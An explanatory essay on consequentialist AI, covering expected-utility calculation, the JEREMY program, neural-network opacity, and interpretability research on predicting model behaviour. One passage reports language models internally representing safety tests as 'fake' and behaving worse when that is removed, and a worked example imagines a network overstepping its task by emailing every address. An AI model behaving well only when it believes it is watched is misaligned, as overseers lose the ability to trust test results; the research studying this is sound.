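# Consequentialist AI: predicting what opaque models will do and measuring the utility a machine should maximise

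## The calculation a consequentialist machine has to make

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an action depends only on how good its consequences are. A consequentialist who thinks it wrong to break a promise will object to its effects on the people let down, and will give no weight to the past promise itself. The best-known form of the view is the classic utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines it as the view that an act is right if and only if the total good it produces for everyone, minus the total bad, is greater than for any other act available to the agent at the time.

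A consequentialist machine is a computer system that chooses its actions by how good their consequences would be. For each action it could take, it needs a forecast of the results and a number for how good each result would be, and both are hard to get. If the machine is a neural network, the people in charge of it also need to predict what the machine itself will do.

### The rule

Few actions have one certain result, so the machine has to weigh several possible results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a person going for a walk when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker can take an umbrella or leave it at home. Each possible result is called an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has a utility of 0, and staying dry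 with free hands has a utility of 10.

Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, which averages out at 4. So the walker should take the umbrella. The average, with each utility weighted by its probability, is the expected utility of the action. In symbols, for an action a and possible outcomes o:

EU(a) = Σ P(o given a) × U(o)

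Σ means "add up over all outcomes". The rule is to choose the action a with the largest EU(a). Stuart Russell and Dawn Song teach this rule to computer science students at Berkeley as the principle of maximum expected utility. In *Rational Decisions*, they also ask where utilities come from and how anyone knows they exist.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose the same walker's utilities are 4 for dry with the umbrella, 2 for wet and 8 for dry with free hands. The ranking and the chance of rain haven't changed, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice changes from taking it to leaving it. Economists call a utility ordinal if it only ranks outcomes and cardinal if it also measures how large the differences are. A machine that averages over uncertain outcomes needs cardinal utilities, although a ranking is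 enough for one that prepares only for the worst case.

Any moral content in the rule comes from the choice of U. Yudkowsky and alexei point out in *Expected utility agent* that such an agent's utilities can reflect selfishness, altruism or a fondness for paperclips. Philosophers disagree about whether U should measure pleasure, satisfied preferences or something else.

Theorists also disagree about what the P in the formula means. Some take it as the agent's own degree of confidence, others as an objective chance, and others as the confidence that the evidence warrants. They also disagree about how to read the word "given". In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time offers you an open box with $1,000 in it and a closed box. She has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take that box alone, and nothing if she predicted that you would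 take both. Evidential decision theorists read P(o given a) as an ordinary conditional probability. They recommend taking only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is inside. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both, because the money is already in the box or it isn't, and either way you end up $1,000 better off.

The two camps agree whenever the action carries no information about the state of the world, as in most everyday choices. But the distinction can matter in practice. People who leave their umbrellas at home mostly stay dry, because they do so on fine days. A machine that estimated P directly from a record of such days, without data on how the sky looked, would recommend leaving the umbrella at home in a storm.

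### A program that does the sum

The clearest program that follows the rule for moral questions is JEREMY, which is also one of the smallest. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wrote it with their colleague Chris Armen. The Andersons work in machine ethics, which tries to make the behaviour of machines ethically acceptable. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY as an implementation of hedonistic act utilitarianism. "Hedonistic" means that pleasure is the only good and displeasure the only bad, and "act" means that each action is judged individually, by its own effects.

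A user of JEREMY describes an action, names a person it affects, and picks one of five grades of pleasure, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three grades of likelihood. The program turns the pleasure grades into 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 and the likelihood grades into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action, and shows the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie.

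The Andersons' fuller version of the algorithm also takes in how long the feeling lasts. Its inputs are the number of people affected and, for each person under each possible action, an intensity (on a scale such as 2 to −2), a duration (in days, say) and a probability:

Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), over everyone affected

This is the expected-utility rule with intensity times duration in place of U. It is slightly restrictive because it gives each person only one possible feeling with one probability, so somebody who might gain a little or lose a lot would need two entries. The calculation doesn't depend on whether one person's gains tend to coincide with another's losses, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values even when the parts are linked.

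A scheduling program for a shared house, for example, can book a party (action A) or a quiet dinner (action B). If enough friends turn up (probability 0.5), the party would give the host a pleasure of 2 for one day. If the noise carries (probability 0.25), the party would also give the neighbour a displeasure of −1 for two days. The dinner would give the host a pleasure of 1 for one day with probability 0.9, and wouldn't bother anyone. The table shows the totals for these estimates and two revisions of them.

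| Estimates | Party (A) | Dinner (B) | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 2 × 1 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.9 | Dinner |
| Chance that friends turn up raised to 0.75 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.9 | Party |
| Same, with the neighbour's displeasure rated −2 | 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 | 0.9 | Dinner |

Changing the forecast reversed the verdict, and then changing the value scale reversed it again. If the neighbour is rated −1, the party scores higher whenever the chance of a good turnout is above 0.7, but at −2 that chance has to be above 0.95. JEREMY's likelihood scale has nothing between 0.5 and 0.8, so at −1 the verdict would depend on whether the user chose "somewhat likely" or "very likely".

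Anderson and colleagues give three reasons for having a machine do this calculation. A program does the arithmetic strictly, while people tend to make a rough estimate. Its designers can make it impartial, whereas people favour themselves and those close to them. It can also go through all the possible actions, including those people tend to overlook. Anderson and colleagues conclude that, given the same data, machines can follow the theory at least as well as people and perhaps better.

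The user of JEREMY supplies every probability and every grade of pleasure, and the program only multiplies and adds. If the user underrates a neighbour's displeasure, the program will reproduce that partiality even though its calculation is impartial. The Andersons and Armen call obtaining such data a problem for AI in general, and they recommend starting with programs that advise people partly because those people can provide it.

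The formula also assumes a good deal of moral theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most of them logically independent. The Andersons' sum assumes nearly all of them, including that only pleasure and pain count, that amounts of them add up across people, that everybody's count equally, and that only the action with the best total is right. A designer could drop any of these and keep the rest, for instance by giving more weight to people who are badly off, but few have tried. The review *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) repeats an argument by Tolmeijer and colleagues that nearly all consequentialist programs in machine ethics use act utilitarianism. It adds that such a program needs both a definition of utility and existing quantities of it. In the later *How Machines Can Advance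 Ethics*, the Andersons themselves prefer a set of several duties to a single sum.

### A standard of rightness or a way of deciding

Most utilitarians offer utility as a criterion of rightness (what makes an act right) rather than a decision procedure (a method for choosing what to do). This is their answer to the old objection that nobody could work out every consequence of every act, for every person, for all time. Bentham did not expect people to run his calculus before every moral judgement, and Sidgwick wrote that the end which supplies the criterion need not be the end at which people consciously aim. Similarly, a good investment is one with a high total return, yet many people do best by buying an index fund and never estimating the return on any share.

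A consequentialist might therefore want a machine that never computes a utility. If a program that follows a few fixed rules brings about better results than one that calculates utilities, the rule-following program is better by the consequentialist's own criterion. The usual reason for expecting people to do better with rules is that they miscalculate. Machines make fewer arithmetic mistakes, as the Andersons argue, but the worst miscalculations come from bad inputs, and the party example shows how small an input error can cause one.

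Good inputs would not remove the difficulty either. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) points out that any agent committed to consequentialism, biological or artificial, has to predict the future, and that even an agent with perfect and instant predictions might not be able to pick the best outcome quickly, because there can be too many options. A machine deciding which of 50 requests to grant faces 2 to the power of 50 combinations, over a thousand trillion. If the requests affect one another, it can't simply judge them one by one. Real programs search some of the combinations and settle for a good answer.

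Some philosophers doubt that the criterion of right action can be separated so neatly from the decision procedure. Brad Hooker agrees that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate. But in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, he argues that it can be problematic to prescribe such rules and then deny them any part in what makes an act right. If a machine faithfully followed its rules when a different act would have done more good, its designers would have to call the act wrong even though they considered the program well designed. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020), which compares moral agents with machines that learn from rewards, goes further. It argues that the criterion often reduces to a mere decision procedure, so it is most coherent to use both at once. The separation still seems worth keeping for somebody building a machine, because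 it lets them compare decision procedures by their results, which is how defenders of the criterion intend it to be used.

Consequentialists also have to decide whether an act's actual or expected consequences make it right or wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the teenager dies when the bus has a freak accident. Alice acted wrongly if actual consequences are what matter, though some utilitarians would add that nobody should blame her. She did the right thing if the standard is expected consequences. A machine can only choose by expected consequences, since the actual ones happen after it chooses.

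Expected utility depends on whose forecast is used. Bob feeds his children a hamburger without noticing that it is rotten, and they fall ill. He didn't foresee the harm, but he easily could have if he had been paying attention. A machine that maximises expected utility on its own forecast makes the same mistake whenever the forecast leaves out something a modest check would have found. Saying that a machine maximised expected utility is therefore a weak defence of it until someone has looked at where the probabilities came from.

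### Calculators and trained networks

JEREMY's calculation is easy to inspect because its programmers wrote down each step, and a user can redo the sum by hand. James Moor, a philosopher of computing, called this kind of machine an explicit ethical agent because it represents ethical principles and uses them to calculate the best action. Most of today's AI systems work differently.

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result to other units. The network takes in text, an image or the state of a game as numbers and produces a word, a label or a move. The weights and the connections between units determine how the network responds to any input. Even a small language model has billions of weights.

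Training sets the network's weights, and nobody chooses them by hand. They start out more or less random, so the network's output is nonsense at first. A training program runs the network on an example, scores the output, and works out for each weight whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have given a better score. It shifts each weight a little in that direction, then repeats the process an enormous number of times. Language models first learn to predict text, and the score at that stage depends on how much probability the network gave to the word that actually came next.

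In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward, a number that a person, a program or another network assigns to what the network did. Training makes actions that lead to high rewards more likely. The reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the good the designers have in mind, and they hope it is high when the result is good.

Training of this kind yields weights that earned good scores in the situations it covered, but those weights need not contain a list of outcomes with a probability and a utility for each. They might contain something that works like one, or they might equally contain a large bundle of habits that earned the same reward. *Expected Utilitarianism* puts a reward-trained machine and a moral agent in the same logical position, since each has to work out the right act from a signal, such as reward or pleasure, that is not itself moral. The comparison is helpful, and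 it also shows what people don't know about the machine. Reward is the criterion during training, but no one wrote the decision procedure, which is whatever the weights compute.

A network labelled "consequentialist" can be very different from a machine that calculates consequences, as an experiment by Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) shows in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They first trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, to be helpful, without any safety training. They then trained copies of it on 1,000 further examples each, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half answers to requests that touched on harm. For the harmful requests, a much larger model criticised and rewrote draft answers under a written "constitution", which for one set of copies contained consequentialist principles drawn from Bentham and Mill. One request was for the better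 time to steal from a convenience store, morning or night. The draft answer discussed traffic and security cameras, and the rewritten one called the theft illegal and unwise and declined to help.

The team then showed the networks statements about ethics and asked whether they would say each one. The network with the consequentialist training agreed significantly more with consequentialist statements than with deontological ones, which put duties and rules ahead of results. This held even when all the harmful requests in its training came from one narrow category.

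So a thousand examples can teach a network to talk like a consequentialist. But the training never supplied probabilities or utilities. The network learned to produce answers like the rewritten ones, which agree that consequences matter, but estimating those consequences is a different skill. Del Pinal and colleagues also warn that if an ethical outlook has no firm basis in what a model learned before this final training, the model's behaviour could become hard to predict as its tasks become less like the training examples.

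In a mixed system, a program computes the expected-utility sum openly but takes its probabilities or utilities from a trained network. Anyone can check the addition, but the inputs are as obscure as the network that produced them. A language model can also write out an expected-utility calculation when a user asks for one, but that calculation is another output of the network and may not reflect what led to the model's choice.

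A network of this sort is an opaque model. People can record its inputs, its outputs and every one of its weights, and still not be able to state reliably why it gave a particular output. For the person who decides whether to use one, this adds a layer to the calculation. Someone who runs JEREMY knows which action it will pick as soon as the inputs are in, and is uncertain only about the world. Someone who runs an opaque model m is uncertain about the action too. The expected utility of putting it to work in a given situation is

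EU(m) = Σ P(a given m) × EU(a), over all the actions a that the model might take

where EU(a) is the earlier sum over outcomes. The new term, P(a given m), is a forecast about the network.

Even a small error in that forecast can change which option is better. In the shared-house example, the party had an estimated utility of 1.0 and the dinner 0.9. Suppose that a trained network books the party 99 times in 100, and that the other time it does something nobody asked for, such as sending the invitation to every address it can find, with an expected utility of −20. Using the network is then worth 0.99 × 1.0 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79, while a program that always books the dinner is worth 0.9. The network is the better choice only if it fails less than about once in 210 runs, and a hundred test runs without a failure would not be enough to establish that.

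## Predicting a network's behaviour from its internals

Testing is one way to estimate P(a given m), the chance that a network m takes an action a, but a test only covers the inputs that somebody thought to try. Another way is to look inside the network for the rule it follows, and work out what it would do in untested cases. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and its activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs.

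### Why the weights are not a forecast

Anyone with a network's weights can find out what it does with a particular input by running it. But a forecast has to cover future inputs, and there are far too many to run in advance. For example, there are 2^40, or over a trillion, possible strings of just 40 opening and closing brackets. A forecaster therefore needs a rule that is much shorter than the network and covers many inputs at once. JEREMY's programmers wrote its rule down, but training a network doesn't produce a written rule.

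Reading a network's internal values one by one doesn't help much in predicting its behaviour. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, gives the example of neuron 456 (one of the network's units) holding the value 0.42. Nobody can say what the 0.42 refers to, because each layer mixes the numbers from the layer before, which weakens any link to a word or a colour.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and the network has to keep track of three features, A, B and C. A feature is a property of the input that the network's calculation responds to, such as the text being in French. The layer can represent A by the pair of values (1, 0), B by (−0.5, 0.87) and C by (−0.5, −0.87), three directions 120 degrees apart. B and C each involve both neurons, and the first neuron takes part in all three features. If the first neuron's value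 is 0.5, the input could contain A at half strength, A together with B, or A together with C. Someone who knew the three directions could still recover the features by measuring how far the activations point along each one, as long as few features were present at once. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. The usual hypothesis is that large models represent many more features than they have neurons. Researchers don't know the directions in advance.

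Part of the difficulty is a lack of time and skill. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) separates opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A network is opaque in practice if people could understand it but lack the training or the time. It may have too many connections to go through, or its developers may replace it within weeks, before anyone has finished a review. It is opaque in principle if nobody, including its developers, is in a position to understand it. The mathematics behind it may be unknown, people may be unable to identify what its layers mean, or it may rewrite its own program as it runs. Wood and Rebera conclude that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. But better tools might help people work out the mathematics and identify what the layers mean, so some of what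 they call opacity in principle may turn out to be opacity in practice.

Demichelis gives a reason to think the problem is permanent, borrowed from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Quine imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean the rabbit, its ears, or a rabbit in that position, and the pointing doesn't settle which. The labels on a network's training photographs are ambiguous in the same way. If every wolf in the photographs stands in snow, the network may learn to apply the label "wolf" to snow. Demichelis argues that engineers face the same problem when they try to work out what the network's categories refer to, and that they can only ever reach partial interpretations.

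A finite set of examples never singles out one rule, but a forecaster only needs to distinguish between possible rules where they lead to different outputs. For example, a network's "wolf" label might track either wolves or snow. These two rules give different answers for a photograph of a husky in snow, so anyone who could tell which one the network uses could predict its answer to that photograph. A partial interpretation may therefore be enough if it covers the differences that will matter in use.

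### What each method lets one predict

Some popular methods, such as LIME and SHAP, do not examine the network's internals. They estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output, for instance which pixels led a classifier to label a photo "wolf". If those pixels show snow, a user can guess that the classifier will mislabel a husky photographed in snow. However, each result is about one input, and the user has to guess which other inputs it applies to.

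Methods for predicting a network's behaviour from its internals depend on its design, and most language models are Transformers. A Transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Each layer in turn updates these lists, and the model computes the next token from the last token's final list. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to that token and all earlier ones, then brings in information from each in proportion to its weight.

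These attention patterns are fairly easy to read because they point at particular tokens. If a head at the end of a sentence puts most of its weight on the main verb, information about the verb can reach the answer, though the answer might not depend on it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that networks rarely need any specific attention pattern to perform well, and that researchers still dispute whether such patterns explain anything.

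A probe tests whether a network's activations contain a given piece of information. For example, a researcher runs the network on French and Spanish passages, records the activations, and fits a simple formula that tells the two groups apart. If the formula also works on new passages, the researcher can use it to identify a passage's language from the activations, but not to predict whether the network will use that information.

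Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Researchers label each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it, and the label is in effect a prediction about which new inputs will activate it. This can find concepts that nobody thought to probe for. But the lists aren't very stable. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

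Ablation and steering change the network while it runs. To ablate an attention head, a researcher replaces its attention pattern with an uninformative one, such as equal attention to all tokens, and measures how the answers change. To steer the network, she replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a feature's direction and α is the strength. Because these methods are interventions, they can show that a component affects the output. Their results directly predict how an altered network behaves on the inputs the researcher used. But someone deciding whether to deploy a model wants to know how the unaltered network behaves on unfamiliar inputs, which interpretability researchers have rarely tried to predict.

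### 270 networks and two rules

Li and colleagues tried to predict the behaviour of 270 small Transformers from their internals. They trained the networks to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid, using data that fit two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires the brackets to pair up properly, which means that o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j, where o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols. Every valid string in the training data satisfied both rules and every invalid string broke both, so a network could classify them all correctly by following either rule.

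The networks had one to three layers and at most about 153,000 weights. They also differed in the number of heads, weight decay (a setting that pushes weights towards zero during training), random starting weights and the order of their training examples. All of them scored at least 99 per cent on new strings of the kind used in training. The team then tested them on 1,000 strings of a kind left out of training. These had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were badly nested, such as `())(()`, whose third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened. A difference like this between the conditions of training or testing and those of use is called a distribution shift. The counting rule accepts all 1,000 strings, while the nesting rule rejects them all.

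Sixty-six networks accepted every one of the new strings, and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent. Another 18 followed neither rule and accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. These 18 all had a single layer and no weight decay. They can't have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the networks learned to override it only on the familiar kind of data. The other 158 networks fell in between, and the three-layer ones varied widely, so the clusters are less distinct than the paper suggests when it describes rule-following as all-or-nothing. In some cases, changing only the starting weights or the order of the examples moved the score on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points. The ordinary test scores did not reveal any of these differences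 between networks.

To predict which rule a network would follow from its internals, the researchers examined its attention at the marker that ends each string, where the network produces its output. They used only familiar strings. They called a position a violation if more brackets had closed than opened by that point. An attention head counted as hierarchical if its weights separated violations from other positions on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contained both. They predicted that a network with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule.

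Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those that had such a head followed the nesting rule on the new strings, and 68 per cent of those that followed the rule had such a head. A network counted as following the rule if it rejected more than half of the new strings, so one correctly predicted to follow it could still wrongly accept nearly half of them. Only three of the 270 networks rejected all the new strings.

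The team also made forecasts for held-out networks. The table shows the chance that each method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | Held-back networks chosen at random | Held-back networks with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
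| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If the forecaster has already seen networks trained in the same way, the training settings predict the rule better than the internals do. When the combination of settings is unfamiliar, the settings are nearly useless for prediction, while the internals still carry some information. Developers of a new large model are usually closer to the second situation. But a score of 0.73 means the method puts more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

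Li and colleagues then tested whether hierarchical heads cause the behaviour that they predict. Most of these heads are of two types. Violation-detecting heads always favour violations, while sign-matching heads favour violations only if the string ends on one and otherwise favour the other positions. The team made every head weight all earlier tokens equally. Networks with violation-detecting heads got worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected if those heads help with the task, but networks with sign-matching heads got better at it. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore predicts that a network follows the nesting rule, even though the heads themselves make it worse at doing so.

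This result comes from sorting heads by their behaviour on the new strings, which a forecaster would not have seen. A quarter of the heads that looked sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the new ones. When the team instead sorted heads by their behaviour on the familiar strings, flattening tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types.

The team also studied 79 larger Transformers, with about 19 million weights each, that turned English statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a network that moves the first auxiliary verb will start with "Doesn't". In these networks, a head that put weight on the main clause's auxiliary predicted use of the correct rule. About 76 per cent of the networks with such a head used the correct rule on unfamiliar sentences, and 85 per cent of the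 networks that used the correct rule had one. Ablating these heads changed almost nothing, so they neither supported nor suppressed the rule. Li and colleagues therefore present the suppressing heads as proof that such a case can exist, without claiming that it is common.

Neither task shows that the approach would work on a large model. The researchers knew both candidate rules from the start, so they knew what kind of attention pattern to look for, and they could check their forecasts against dozens or hundreds of similar networks. Nobody has a list of the rules a commercial language model might have learned, and there may be only one network of its kind. Li and colleagues also expect individual heads to matter less in larger networks.

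### Large models in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, says that researchers often can't trace how a particular input leads to a particular output in the models in general use. Interpretability methods need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but computer scientists can't yet offer "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. No one can work out a limit on failures, such as the one the shared-house example called for, from a large model's weights.

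That was in February. In July, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published one of the strongest positive results so far. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation disposes a model to say, either immediately or later on. They start with an activation at a middle layer and calculate how much a tiny change in it would alter the final layer, at that token and at all later ones. This gives a grid of sensitivities, known as a Jacobian matrix. They average the grids over many positions in 1,000 prompts, so that what remains is the activation's usual effect and not its role in one particular text. To read a new activation h, they multiply it by the averaged matrix J and apply the model's own procedure for turning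 final activations into words:

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for converting them into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and gives mostly uninterpretable results in the earlier layers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. In the middle layers the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" component of the activations for the "ant" component, the answer changed to 6. They repeated this kind of swap on 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both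 Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so the lens had found something that the models used to answer these questions.

But the lens can also show a concept that the model isn't using for the task at hand. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the question was. When the researchers asked for a famous author in the passage's language, swapping in "French" changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. A forecaster could not tell from the reading alone which task depended on "Spanish". The lens is also incomplete, because the components it reads account for at most about 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activations, and in its basic form it can name only concepts that correspond to a single token.

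Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to safety tests. In some of them it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as a test. Removing the components for these words sometimes led to harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. A model that behaves well when it represents its situation as a test might not do so elsewhere, so forecasts based on test results could be wrong.

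Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is more cautious about that last experiment. His review appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of commentaries that Anthropic invited. He points out that removing the component for a word also makes the model less likely to write that word, which alone could change what it does next. He is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives some access to it. He expects the lens to be clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model and less useful for confirming them. He also expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and would like more data on how often that happens.

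Nanda's team repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, and reproduced the core claims with weaker effects. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and Nanda says the cause could be the team's errors or a less capable model. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step. He thinks those questions were too easy to show whether Qwen had taken the step.

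None of this gives a value for P(a given m). A reading from the lens is a list of words, and until somebody measures how often such lists mislead, developers can't use it as a probability in an expected-utility sum. They can still use it to decide what to test next.

### Whether a forecast needs a cause

Many interpretability researchers accept an explanation only after an intervention has confirmed it. Li and colleagues think this is too strict. They take an instrumentalist view of science, in which a theory succeeds if it predicts what people will observe. They point out that geneticists learned from correlations that red hair goes with an unusual response to painkillers, without first working out the mechanism. The bracket networks that Li and colleagues studied are similar, since a sign-matching head predicts that a network will follow the nesting rule even though the head itself works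 against that rule.

A correlation may fail in new conditions if nobody knows what produces it. The table gives some support to this, as the score for hierarchical heads fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when the training settings were unfamiliar. Li and colleagues also cite a finding by Huang and colleagues that features with a causal role predict a model's errors under changed conditions better than features without one. In the question-forming networks, ablating the telltale heads did not change the behaviour, so a developer who trained a network to avoid such a pattern might lose the warning sign and keep the behaviour.

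Causal findings can also fail to hold under new conditions. Flattening the attention in the bracket networks lowered their accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but it often had large effects on the new strings. A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered. The effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated across networks, at 0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

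A forecaster can sometimes predict a network's behaviour without a causal explanation, and may still be wrong about new cases with one. Someone with hundreds of similar networks can check a sign against their behaviour and use it without knowing why it works. A developer with one new model can't do that and has to rely more on causal experiments, which should also include unfamiliar inputs. In either case, anyone who wants to change the behaviour needs to know its cause. For example, removing the heads that matched the sign in order to weaken the nesting rule would have strengthened it.

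Gurnee and colleagues put their account to a harder test of this kind. They argued that if a model's silent reasoning runs through things it might later say, then training it in what to say should also change what it does. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, but did not train the ethical behaviour itself. The model then behaved measurably better even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the newly implanted concepts from its activations largely undid the improvement. Nanda replies that other theories of how language models work could have suggested the same training, so the success doesn't favour this one by much. Still, the prediction could have failed, and it concerned how an unaltered network would behave in situations that the training had not directly covered.

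## Predicting behaviour in new conditions from past behaviour

Many people who have to decide whether to use a model can't look inside it, so they have to predict how it will behave in new conditions from a record of its past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, Google DeepMind, 2025) works out how much people can predict from such a record. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can predict a system by describing it as if it had beliefs and goals. For example, a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Somebody who describes the bear this way can guess what it might do as the climate changes, without knowing anything about its brain.

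### What the observer knows

Bellot and colleagues assume that the system acts as if it had a world model, which represents how actions lead to outcomes, and chose the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. They write the world model as a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable. That equation determines the variable's value from its causes, some of which are hidden. To work out what would happen if a drug fixed a patient's blood pressure, one replaces the equation for blood pressure with the fixed value and keeps the other equations.

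A system is grounded in its training environment if its world model is right about the effects of its actions there. In symbols,

P̂_a(v) = P_a(v) for every action a

where v is any combination of values of the variables, P_a is the true probability when the system takes action a, and P̂_a is the probability according to the world model. Grounding is plausible for a system that learned by trying actions and receiving rewards in that environment. It doesn't guarantee that the world model is right about any other environment.

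The observer has an unlimited record of what followed each action in training, including the utility, but she can't see the system's world model. The record must include some uses of every action, so the system must have explored a little before its behaviour settled. The system is weakly predictable in a new condition if she can rule out at least one action because a particular alternative scores higher under every world model that fits the record. It is strongly predictable if she can rule out all the actions but one. Weak predictability may be enough if the action she can rule out is the dangerous one.

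### Two treatments and a second drug

Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical system that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. The utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, so expected utility is the probability of recovery. Blood pressure also affects the disease, and 40 per cent of the patients seen in training have blood pressure at a level L. A hospital wants to use the system for patients who all take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at L.

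Hidden factors such as fitness divide the patients into five equally common types. The table shows who recovers with each treatment in training, and who would recover with the second drug according to two possible world models, A and B. Each pair of answers gives the result for treatment 0 first, then treatment 1.

| Patient type | Pressure at L in training | Recovery in training (0 / 1) | With the drug, model A (0 / 1) | With the drug, model B (0 / 1) |
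| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| 2 | No | No / Yes | No / No | Yes / No |
| 3 | No | Yes / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| 5 | No | No / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| Expected utility | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both world models reproduce the training results exactly, so the system is grounded whichever one it has. It will give the new patients treatment 1 if it has model A and treatment 0 if it has model B, but the observer can't tell which model it has. Treatment 1 was the better choice in training, but a forecast that the system will keep choosing it is wrong for every new patient if the system has model B.

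The models differ only in their predictions for types 2, 3 and 5. Patients of types 1 and 4 had their blood pressure at L anyway, so the drug makes no difference to them and the record already shows how they respond. For the other 60 per cent, the record shows what each treatment does only at a different blood pressure, so a world model can predict any response at L and still fit the record.

### What a record can rule out

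The main theorem turns this into a general test. Suppose the observer wants to rule out action b because action a is better. She has to make the least favourable assumption about a, that it fails in every case the record doesn't cover, and the most favourable one about b, that it succeeds in all of them. If a still comes out ahead, no world model that fits the record can favour b. When the utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the new condition fixes some variable at the value z, the test is

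P_a(z and success) − [P_b(z and success) + 1 − P_b(z)] > 0

Here P_b(z) is the share of training cases that have the value z when the system takes action b, so 1 − P_b(z) is the share that the training data leave undetermined.

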